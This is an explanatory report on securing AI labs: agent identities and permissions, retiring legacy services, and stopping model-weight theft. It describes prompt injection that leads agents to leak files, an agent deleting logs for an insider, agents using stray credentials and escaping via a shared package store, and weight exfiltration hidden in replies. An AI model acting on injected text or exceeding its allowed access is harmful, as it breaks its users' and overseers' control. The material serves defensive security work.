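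Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends techniques such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which tie a token to a private key that the program uses to sign its requests. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. Against leaks of this kind, a long-lived token tied to a key may be safer than one that expires after an hour but works for anyone. Neither gives much protection against an intruder on the machine that stores the key.

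Frequent renewal makes the whole company depend on the issuer. If 10,000 programs renew their hourly certificates every half hour, the issuer has to sign 480,000 certificates a day. If it fails, the first programs lose access after 30 minutes, whereas with 90-day tokens the staff would usually have weeks to repair it. Some engineers will want a long-lived spare token for such an emergency, and that token needs as much protection as the tokens that the certificates replaced.

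### Whose permissions does an agent use?

A company can give an AI agent a certificate just as it would give one to any other program. Deciding what the agent may do is harder, because the agent does different work for different people, and often nobody knows in advance which files or tools a task will involve.

The easiest solution is to run the agent on an engineer's computer under the engineer's own account. NIST calls this a common and convenient model, and it requires no setup. But the agent can do everything the engineer can. If an engineer with access to 400 code repositories asks for a small repair in one of them, the agent also gets access to the 399 it doesn't need.

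People also have more access than they need on any given day, but most cause no trouble. They work slowly, they know roughly what would get them fired, and few go through hundreds of repositories out of curiosity. NIST warns that agents given broad instructions can quickly try many ways to reach a goal, and may use forgotten credentials they find. The log will also record the agent's actions under the engineer's name, though the engineer may not have known about them. If a file disappears, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent deleted it.

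*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each AI agent its own identity. The company would give each agent unique keys or certificates and refuse any agent that isn't in a central register. The log then shows what each agent did, and the company can restrict or close an agent's account without locking out a person.

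Separate accounts create another problem if many people share the agent. To be useful to everyone, a coding agent might need to read every repository, including some that most of its users can't. An intern could then ask the agent for code the intern isn't allowed to see.

Delegated permission avoids this by keeping track of both the agent and the person it is working for. The agent should be able to do only what the user may do, the company allows that kind of agent to do, and the task requires. The engineer might have access to 400 repositories and the agent to 250, because the company keeps agents out of its security code. If the task concerns one repository that both may read, the agent can read only that one. When the intern asks for forbidden code, the request fails because the intern doesn't have access to it.

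The technology for identifying both the user and the agent mostly exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people connect one online service to another, has an extension for tokens that name both the person and the program acting for them. A service that receives such a token can check the permissions of both.

*T* is much harder to determine. Users won't want to list permissions for each task, and an agent that wrote its own list could ask for too much. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they leave the question open. A workable compromise may be to start with the permissions that similar tasks have needed and make the agent request any others.

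Systems also need to check an agent's permissions before each action, not just at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a fictional example in which a system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the system reuses its earlier decision to allow access, the attacker can use the agent to change customers' accounts and then reach other agents that handle refunds.

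An agent can disclose too much even when each decision to let it read a file was correct. Booth and colleagues ask what should happen when an agent combines information from many sources, all of which the user may see, into something more sensitive than any of them. A list of meeting times and a list of visitors are each usually harmless, but together they may reveal who is negotiating with whom. Ordinary permission systems label files and databases, but not the answers an agent composes.

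### When a trusted program does an intruder's work

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded statistics about its use. The folder also contained the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

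Hardy called this the "confused deputy" problem. The compiler was genuine and used only its own permissions, but it used them on behalf of someone who lacked them, so checking its identity would not have helped.

Agents are unusually easy to confuse because they take instructions in ordinary language. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's fictional cases, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. An insider without special rights asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing evidence that the insider couldn't have deleted directly. Delegated permission would have prevented the deletion, because deleting logs was not in the insider's *U*. The agencies also advise companies to run agents where they can't write to logs.

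Delegation helps less against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to summarise bug reports from the public, one of which contains an instruction to copy a private file into a public reply. The engineer and the agent may both read the file and post replies, so *U* and *A* allow both actions. Only a narrow *T* blocks the leak, because summarising the reports doesn't require posting publicly.

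Another defence is to withdraw permissions once an agent has read text from an untrusted source. After opening the bug reports, for example, it could no longer send messages outside the company. This requires a record of where everything in the agent's working memory came from, and Booth and colleagues list tracking such data flows among the subjects NIST might study. The rule would be safe but fairly restrictive, because an agent that can't change code after looking something up on the web can't do much of a programmer's job.

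### Credentials that the agent never holds

Under Anthropic's new rules, outside testers should also keep API keys out of the test environment, because an agent can't reveal a credential it has never held. By default, the environment's only external connection should be to the model.

To keep keys away from an agent, a company can put a relay program, called a proxy, between the agent and the services it uses. The agent sends a request without a key. The proxy identifies the sandbox that sent it, checks whether that sandbox may make such a request, adds the key and passes the request on. The agent sees only the reply. If an injected instruction told the agent to print all its keys, it would have none to print. The proxy would also keep the agent from sharing keys with other agents, as OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face credentials.

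The agent can still misuse whatever access the proxy allows. For example, an agent allowed to delete files through the proxy can delete the wrong ones without having the key. The proxy is also worth attacking because it holds many keys. If one proxy serves every sandbox with the same rights, it resembles the package store through which OpenAI's agents got out. Giving each sandbox separate rights limits the damage.

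OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports changes with a similar purpose. The company has reduced standing privileges in its research environment and says it designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these boundaries. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has tightened tool access and strengthened weight encryption for its more capable models. OpenAI gives no figures for the reduction in privileges, so outsiders can't judge its size.

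People can defeat these identity and access controls by giving an agent their passwords, which NIST describes as a common habit. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. Its rules warn against using it to collect sensitive information, but a user who wants the job finished may type in a password anyway.

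### Thirty thousand agents at once

About 30,000 agents have run at the same time on one of Anthropic's internal platforms. If each worked for 20 minutes before another took its place, the platform would need 90,000 new identities an hour, or more than two million a day. That is too many to register by hand, so the system that starts an agent has to create its identity and delete it when the agent finishes. Otherwise, orphaned accounts will accumulate far faster than they do from forgotten pipelines.

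Agents also start other agents to do parts of a task. GitLab's proposed rule that an automated account can't create another would stop this, so companies that want sub-agents need a looser rule. The Australian Signals Directorate would forbid an agent to change its own permissions. It would let an agent pass them on only with approval, or if the grant has an expiry time and appears in a record of who granted what to whom. A sub-agent should get fewer permissions than the agent that started it. If an engineer's agent can read ten files and needs help with two of them, the sub-agent should be able to read only those two.

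Human approval can't cover this much activity. If each of the 30,000 agents asked for approval once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the company would need 250 people answering without a break. NIST compares the likely result to a known trick in which attackers send somebody login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. One remedy under development is to approve an agent's whole plan at the start, which NIST likens to a flight plan, and require new approval only for departures from it.

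The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human for the most serious ones. This resembles two-person authorisation but is probably weaker, because a poisoned document that misleads one agent may well mislead the others if they all read it and run on the same model. Agents that use different models and different information would check one another better.

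Anthropic relies largely on automated controls for its own agents. It runs the most autonomous ones in sandboxes or checks their actions with classifiers, programs that sort activity into acceptable and suspect. It also automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that an employee could still do so in August 2026.

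The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is much more cautious than what AI companies do in practice. An agent that writes infrastructure code or runs experiments on an unreleased model would be hard to fit into that category.

### Agent identity standards

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 to find out whether it should build and document a working example of agent identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the responses, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) NIST has not yet produced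 the practice guide it plans as the final result.

Existing and draft standards cover parts of the problem. For example, SPIFFE defines names and certificates for running programs, and the free software SPIRE carries out the attestation.

| Task | Candidate standard | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a running agent | SPIFFE | Whether an identity should last for one task or longer, and which details it should include |
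| Limit what the agent may do | OAuth 2.0 with Rich Authorization Requests, which allow finer permissions | How to set limits for actions that nobody can predict |
| Pass permission from one agent to another | Transaction Tokens | How to link the last action in a chain to the person who authorised the first |
| Create and remove accounts | SCIM, which keeps accounts up to date across systems | How to replace and cancel the keys of agents that may exist for minutes |

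Specialists disagree about how much AI agents need new identity standards. NIST argues that existing standards are the right foundation and that most problems come from not following them. The July break-in partly supports this view. A shared credential at OpenAI and exposed credentials at Hugging Face both contributed to it, and the companies could have avoided both problems without a new standard. Companies can replace shared and long-lived tokens now, before there is agreement on what an agent's identity should contain.

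But identity gives less assurance about an agent than about an ordinary program. When the weight store authenticates the evaluation loader, the company has a fairly good idea of what the loader will do, because someone wrote and reviewed its code. Two agents can run the same code and weights, hold equally valid certificates and still behave differently because one has read a malicious web page. A certificate helps the company limit the agent and trace what it did, but attestation can't show whether the agent is still doing what its user asked.

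NIST has also postponed some of the hardest cases. Its first project will cover agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. It will exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, although an AI company that offers its models to the public constantly receives requests from such agents.

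## Why are legacy and shared services retired, and how?

Certificates and narrow permissions protect only the services that check them, and older services often don't. A company can update an old service, isolate it or remove it. Removing it is safest if nobody needs it, but it can be hard to tell whether anybody does.

A legacy service is risky because it keeps its permissions and weak login rules after people have forgotten it. When a company starts to require hardware keys, it may exempt an old test system in case the change breaks something. A few years later, nobody installs the system's updates or reads its alerts. A ten-year-old server with an attentive owner may be safer than a six-month-old one whose owner has moved to another team, because neglect matters more than age.

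A shared service can be dangerous even if it is new and well run, because it connects workloads that the company meant to isolate. If sandboxes can all read and write files in the same store, there is a route between every pair of them. Ten sandboxes make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Updating the store fixes its known flaws but leaves these connections in place, as OpenAI found with its package store in July 2026.

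### A forgotten test account at Microsoft

In late November 2023, the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test account that had a password but no second login step. The account belonged to a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. According to Microsoft (2024), the hackers used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so the failures did not trigger a block.

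From that account the hackers reached an old test application, a program with its own permissions, that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to mailboxes. They read the email of some senior leaders and of legal and cybersecurity staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after they got in.

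A week later Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code. By 8 March, Microsoft had found that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to get into source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other.

Microsoft already had rules that might well have prevented this. It says that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policies would turn on multifactor login. But those policies didn't cover the old tenant. Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its legacy systems immediately, even if that disrupted its business. Deleting the test application would have been better still, because even an attacker who took over a well-protected account couldn't use permissions that no longer existed.

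An AI company could easily have the same weakness, such as an account from a finished evaluation that can still read the weight store. The Microsoft breach is less useful for judging whether the intruder would get the weights out, because Midnight Blizzard took emails and documents, which are far smaller than weights, and in January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached any AI systems. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has also had less time to accumulate old systems than Microsoft, which has been doing so since the 1970s. That may not help Anthropic much, because it worried that it was adding machines faster than it could secure them.

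### A signing key that stayed valid

In May 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government, known as Storm-0558, began reading other people's email with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. The key signed the tokens that show a user has logged in, so anyone who had it could make a token in a user's name without knowing the password. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, gives the official US account of the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

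Microsoft had one login system for consumers and another for organisations. The organisations' system replaced its keys automatically, while staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand and not very often. In 2021 this manual work contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for ageing keys.

Tokens signed with a consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. But customers had asked for a single place to look up the valid keys for both consumer and organisational accounts, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that checked tokens. As a result, organisations' mail systems accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The hackers reached the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The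 State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written.

The old key was a legacy risk, and the common list of keys was a shared-service risk. The Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating their replacement or set up an alert for old keys. It also found that the hackers could not have reached any organisation's mail without the flaw in token checking.

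The Board's finding about the key is slightly weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how the hackers got it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. It published a likely explanation in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that it lacked the evidence for it, and didn't correct it until March 2024. If the hackers stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, regular replacement would have made it useless, but if they had a lasting way to reach Microsoft's keys, they could have stolen the next one too.

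The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. It also recommends keeping a record of every token, so that the system can reject one it never issued even if its signature is genuine. Google rebuilt much of its login system this way after hackers linked to the same group broke into the company in 2009.

An AI company's signing key would mostly give access to the company's own services and its users' accounts, not to foreign ministries' mail. But an intruder who had it could pose as any program or engineer allowed to access the weight store. OpenAI's sign-on system had a very similar flaw in checking tokens and accepted some that Hacktron's researchers had taken from a public forum. A company that buys its login system from a supplier can't retire the supplier's keys and may not know how old they are.

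### What Anthropic and OpenAI have removed

Anthropic says it retired legacy infrastructure configurations and shared internal services as part of the security work it began in April 2026. Teams reassigned to that work and related projects had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their normal jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so it is unclear whether teams had to delete their old services or could restrict them instead.

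After the July break-in, OpenAI reconfigured its research environment to "remove potentially vulnerable shared services". This could mean all shared services or only the ones it considered vulnerable. If it removed only those, the services it kept may have flaws that nobody knows about yet, as the package store did.

OpenAI also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still paused. This approach is slow and expensive, but unlike searching for forgotten workloads, it keeps them off unless somebody asks for them.

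Old code can also cause trouble without an intruder. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. While tracing this to several misconfigurations, it found other problems in code that had become messy. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them.

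Neither company has published figures that show how much old infrastructure it had. Microsoft is a far larger company, but its self-reported figures suggest how much can accumulate. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources. By April 2025, the company had also removed 6.3 million tenants.

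### Retiring an old checkpoint server

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Decommissioning assets* that retiring a system can be highly expensive and complex, and that doing it badly can have severe consequences. Most of the work comes before and after the shutdown.

Imagine a server that a research team set up in 2023 to store checkpoints of a model that the company no longer offers. The server accepts one shared token from any machine on the internal network. The team has broken up, and the engineer who ran the server has left. The security team could retire it like this:

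1. It makes an inventory by comparing the cloud provider's bill, a scan of the network and the company's register of machines. The server is on the bill and in the scan but not in the register. It holds 60 checkpoints, and three of them belong to the model from which the company trained a current product, so they are still valuable.
2. It finds an owner, who must have the authority to switch the server off. Nobody volunteers, so the head of infrastructure gives the job to the manager of the storage team.
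3. It records all the server's traffic for 90 days. A nightly evaluation, a backup job, a monitoring tool and one researcher's script connect to it. They all use the same token, so the security team has to identify them by machine and ask the people who run them.
4. It provides a replacement. It copies the three useful checkpoints to the main weight store, checks that the hashes match, and gives the evaluation program a certificate that lets it read only those three. The researcher turns out not to need the script any more.
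5. It announces a trial shutdown and blocks all connections to the server for two weeks, leaving the disks untouched. On the ninth day a half-yearly audit program fails. The security team moves that program to the new store and starts the two weeks again.
6. It revokes every credential, including the shared token, the administrators' logins, the server's own account and any keys stored on its disks. Two other old services turn out to accept the same token, so it would have gone on working if the team had only removed the server.
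7. It deletes the checkpoints, the backups in another building and the snapshots that the cloud provider made automatically. If the company encrypted the files, it also destroys the key, which makes any copy that the team missed unreadable.
8. It checks for remaining calls. For a year, the server's old network name leads to a small program that refuses every request and records where it came from. A request could come from a forgotten program or from an intruder working from old notes.

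If the company gives the server's network address to a new machine too soon, forgotten programs will send their requests, and perhaps their access tokens, to whoever controls that machine. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells government bodies that are retiring a system to notify its users and the owners of all connected systems.

A company has to judge how long to watch the traffic. A 90-day window catches nearly every monthly job, but only about half of half-yearly jobs and about a quarter of yearly ones. The two-week shutdown had about an 8% chance of catching a half-yearly job, so the imaginary team was lucky. A company that can't wait a year should ask its finance, legal and audit staff about rare jobs before it deletes anything.

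Administrators call the trial shutdown a "scream test" because they disconnect a machine and wait to see who complains. A system administrator writing for Red Hat, a software company, describes a 30-day process, used at two employers, that included two weeks with the machine unplugged. Microsoft engineers used the method when they lacked a good inventory and didn't always know who owned a server.

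Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* says the company now finds most unused machines from automatic usage data. This is less disruptive than switching machines off to see who complains, but usage data shows only that something is calling a service, not whether anyone still needs it. While retiring Skype for Business internally, Microsoft found that some background systems and small groups were still using it, possibly without people realizing it.

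Old configurations also tend to come back. A template for new machines might still contain the old server, so the next automatic rebuild would recreate it. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, which draws on an interview with the people running the company's clean-up, describes preventing such risks from reappearing as harder than removing them. A company can check every night for machines that aren't in its register and block them until somebody claims them.

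### Outages, and services that have to stay

People often leave an old service alone for fear of causing an outage, which is reasonable up to a point. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys because replacing them had contributed to an outage. Its mistake was to go more than two years without automating the replacements or retiring the old key.

The risk of an outage comes mostly at the time of removal, while the risk of a break-in continues for as long as the service runs. If removing a server has a 10% chance of causing an outage, and keeping it has a 2% chance per year of a break-in, the two chances are about equal after five years. A break-in is also worse, because staff can usually end an outage during a trial shutdown by reconnecting the server, but they can't get stolen weights back. Removing a server that holds weights is therefore probably worthwhile even if it is fairly disruptive.

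Some services can't be retired yet. The old checkpoint server, for example, might be the only machine that can convert files from an outdated format. The company can then put it on a separate network with no internet connection, behind a relay that checks each caller's certificate. The server should have credentials that work nowhere else. A senior manager should also have to renew the exception every six months, because otherwise the server will soon be forgotten. An intruder who gets past the relay will still find a weak server, but won't be able to get much further.

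A shared service is often too useful to remove without a substitute. Nearly every sandbox needs software packages, for example, so the company can split the package store instead of removing it. If ten separate stores each served 100 of the thousand sandboxes, the number of pairs of sandboxes connected through a store would fall from 499,500 to 49,500. The stores could receive packages from a central copy that the sandboxes can't reach. However, staff would have to update ten stores instead of one, and may forget some.

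Sharing code can improve security. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that all of a cloud company's services use the same code to check tokens. Microsoft used several versions, which made correct checks harder to enforce and complicated the repair. A flaw in shared code affects every service that uses it. Unlike a store that everyone can write to, though, the code runs as a separate copy in each service, so an intruder who takes over one copy doesn't automatically reach the others.

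### Letting models search for what people forgot

AI gives companies less time to do this work. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that models are making "forgotten permissions" and old flaws easier to find and exploit. He had a publicly available model examine his very simple personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. One was an insecure version of jQuery, a common library of web code. The model removed the library instead of updating it.

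OpenAI has used its models on its own systems in a similar way. *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint, run as an internal "code red", in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. The company is turning the sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory. Agents compare cloud records, configuration files and lists of owners to build an inventory, and link each exposed service to its code and the team responsible. They look for flaws, try to reproduce them in a temporary copy of the system, and write fixes. People review the important changes.

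| OpenAI's figure | What it measures | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | How many were open |
| 90.6% | Ownership assignments that teams accepted | Who owned the rest |
| 37% | Duplicates among the findings | How many findings there were |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | How many of the others were real but hard to test |
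| 0.81% | False positives left after that test | How many real flaws the agents missed |
| 0.53% | Repairs that OpenAI had to undo | How many repairs there were |

All these figures come from OpenAI, on a page that promotes its products and invites readers to apply for its security models, install its plugin or talk to their account team. The page doesn't give the totals behind the percentages. Still, the low false-positive rate is plausible, because a flaw that an agent has reproduced on a running system is probably real.

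The ownership figure matters most for legacy services. Early in the sprint, people had to look up the right team themselves. OpenAI then gave its agents the same information in a reusable form. If teams accept 90.6% of assignments, someone has to sort out nearly one in ten by hand. Forgotten services are probably overrepresented among those, because their records are missing or outdated.

The sprint figures count only repairs, and OpenAI hasn't said how many old services it retired as a result of the sprint. It found that repairs its engineers had accepted into the code were not always running on every machine. A retirement can be incomplete in the same way if an engineer deletes a service from the configuration files but a copy keeps running on a machine that the update never reached.

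## What stops weights from leaving once someone can reach them?

A company can shorten its access list, but some accounts have to stay on it, and an intruder may take over any of them. The company therefore also needs defences that work after the intruder has opened the files, when the intruder still has to get a terabyte of data off the company's systems.

### Blocking and capping outbound traffic

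To control outbound traffic, the company blocks every outside connection that a machine holding weights tries to open, except those to the few destinations the work requires, such as the servers that pass replies to users. It also caps how much data can go to each destination, because a thief who can't open a new route will try a permitted one.

Bandwidth caps work unusually well for weights because weights are so large. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, about 9 days at 10 megabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

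A popular service can't set its total cap that low. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is 3 TB a day, so a cap high enough for all the replies is also high enough for three copies of a 1 TB model.

Capping each server separately works better. If a thousand servers share those 3 TB, each needs only 3 gigabytes (GB) a day, and a thief who controls one server would need at least 333 days to send out the model. A thief who controls all thousand could take a different piece from each and finish in eight hours. The caps therefore help most if breaking into one server doesn't give a thief access to the others.

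*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that compressing the replies would allow tighter caps, because text shrinks much more easily than weights do. If the replies shrank to a fifth of their size, the 333 days would become more than four years. The paper also suggests having the most capable model only answer questions from a weaker one, in very few bits, while the weaker model writes the reply. The most capable model's weights would then sit behind an extremely low-bandwidth connection, but the quality of the reply would depend partly on the weaker model.

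Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, calling them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't that low yet. An early benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

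Anthropic has since added the default block on outbound traffic from its computing clusters, but it doesn't appear to have published the size of its caps or the number of exceptions to the block. OpenAI has published even less. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists "egress controls" (limits on outbound traffic) among the company's defences but doesn't describe them.

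Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. This would suit stored checkpoints and some unreleased models. A model that serves the public can't be fully air-gapped because it has to send replies to users outside the network.

### Smaller copies and stolen pieces

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can repair a damaged copy later with further training, which allows much stronger compression.

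Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to about 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it also got far less training after compression.

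They suggest that larger models may compress even further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per parameter, because the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed numerically close to the originals. They didn't test how well the compressed model worked, so it's unclear whether a frontier model would still be usable after that much compression. But even the more modest figure of 1.15 bits per parameter is worrying, because it shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 1 TB to 144 GB.

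The table shows how this changes the value of a cap, using an invented 5% chance that the company notices the theft on any given day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is then 0.95 to the power of *T*.

| Cap | Time for 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time for 144 GB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | Nearly 100% | 2 minutes | Nearly 100% |
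| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 62% | 32 hours | 93% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.9% | 13 days | 51% |

A cap only slows a thief down, so it achieves little unless someone is watching. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, and at that rate a thief would have a 91% chance of going undetected for all 93 days.

The thief can also collect the weights in pieces, from different servers or on different days, because the copies are identical. Brown and colleagues tested a defence in which the company keeps rewriting the weights in different but equivalent forms, so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder. Training a model to resist compression helped only slightly.

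A watermark that records where and when the company made a copy worked better. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training. It wasn't tested against someone trying to remove it.

### Studying a model without copying it

Researchers who study a model's internal calculations could get a similar cap. RAND suggests a server that runs their code but lets very little data out. For example, a researcher could write an analysis program and try it on a small public model. The server would then run it on the real weights, without a network connection, and return charts, scores and short tables up to a daily limit.

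If each person can transfer only 100 megabytes a day, one dishonest researcher would need about 27 years to take out a 1 TB model. The limit works even if the researcher disguises the weights as test results, which a person checking the files might not recognise. But RAND's SL3 would allow up to 100 people to use such a system, and an intruder who took over all their accounts would need only 100 days, or about two weeks for the 144 GB version. The company should therefore also limit the total that all the accounts can transfer each day.

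Such a limit would hardly affect researchers who only need scores, for example to compare how two versions of a model behave, but it would be a nuisance for anyone who works with activations. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token in each, the activations for a thousand-token document come to 2 GB, or 20 days' allowance. The researcher would have to do all the analysis on the server, including training any helper models that look for patterns in activations.

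Exploratory research would probably suffer most, because a researcher who sees something odd usually wants to look at the raw numbers straight away. Outside academics would also find it harder to check published results. There appears to be no public measurement of how much such restrictions slow research.

### Decrypting weights only inside verified hardware

Traffic limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and Brown and colleagues don't include this kind of theft in their calculations. A company can make a stolen disk useless by encrypting it and keeping the key elsewhere. RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and Anthropic says it has procedures for destroying old storage media.

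The model can't run on encrypted numbers, however, so on an ordinary server the weights are readable in memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap:

1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key service. The server's disk holds only the encrypted file.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, which the server's own operating system and administrators then can't read.
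3. The processor computes hashes of the software that the confidential machine has loaded and signs them, using a secret that the chip protects. The AI chip separately proves that it is genuine and in its protected mode.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this confidential machine can read.
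5. The confidential machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection.

The AI chip has to be included because prompts, weights and activations all pass through its memory, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The third step also improves on the attestation of ordinary programs, because the evidence comes from the hardware instead of the operating system.

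According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing protects weights from administrators of the server, storage, network and data centre, but not from flaws in the approved software or from someone who controls the key service. A company that adopts it can stop worrying about many administrators, but has to worry more about the few people who approve software and release keys. Two-person authorisation is especially useful for those two tasks.

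Chips that support confidential computing are already on sale. NVIDIA's H100 was the first AI chip of its type to support it, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). Google's cloud offers the H100 with confidential computing, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The newer Blackwell chips support it too.

How much the protection slows work depends on the settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured software handled 1 to 3% less work, and software on standard settings handled 30 to 40% less. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing firm, which has an interest in the low figure, although they also published the high one.

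Models too large for one chip raise a further problem. A trillion-parameter model may need all eight chips in a server, and on machines with NVIDIA's B300 chips, the software that manages the connections between chips runs outside the protected area. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the customer can't yet verify this software or the routes it sets up. This gap matters little for a model that fits on one chip.

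The best-known weakness is physical access, which NVIDIA says the system does not protect against. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches a device to a server's memory and extracts secret keys, including some that processors use for attestation. An attacker with the attestation keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key service would then send it the key to the weights. Confidential computing is supposed to keep out the cloud company's staff, but they are among the people with the easiest physical access to the machines. A developer therefore still needs locked cages, cameras and some trust in whoever runs the building.

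Anthropic has studied the approach with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Their paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), sets out design principles and risks, but it isn't evidence that Claude already runs this way.

### Weights hidden in a model's replies

An intruder who takes over the software that runs the model could smuggle the weights out by hiding them in the model's replies, a technique called steganography. For instance, where either "big" or "large" would fit, the server could output "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The reply would look normal to the user and pass any filter that searches for strange text.

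Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose detecting exfiltration by running the model again. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks a token using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which reply the server should have given.

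A separate gateway logs each prompt, reply and seed. A verification server, isolated from the one that answers users, reruns a random sample and flags tokens that don't match. Checking a reply takes much less computing than writing it, because the model can check every token of a finished reply in a single pass.

Honest servers don't always match exactly. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which sometimes changes which of two almost equally good tokens is chosen. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undecided. The verifier has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, so a thief can still hide data in those choices. If the verifier accepts *n* tokens at some point in the reply, the thief can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, which is one bit for two tokens and none for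 one.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the verifier cut the data a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

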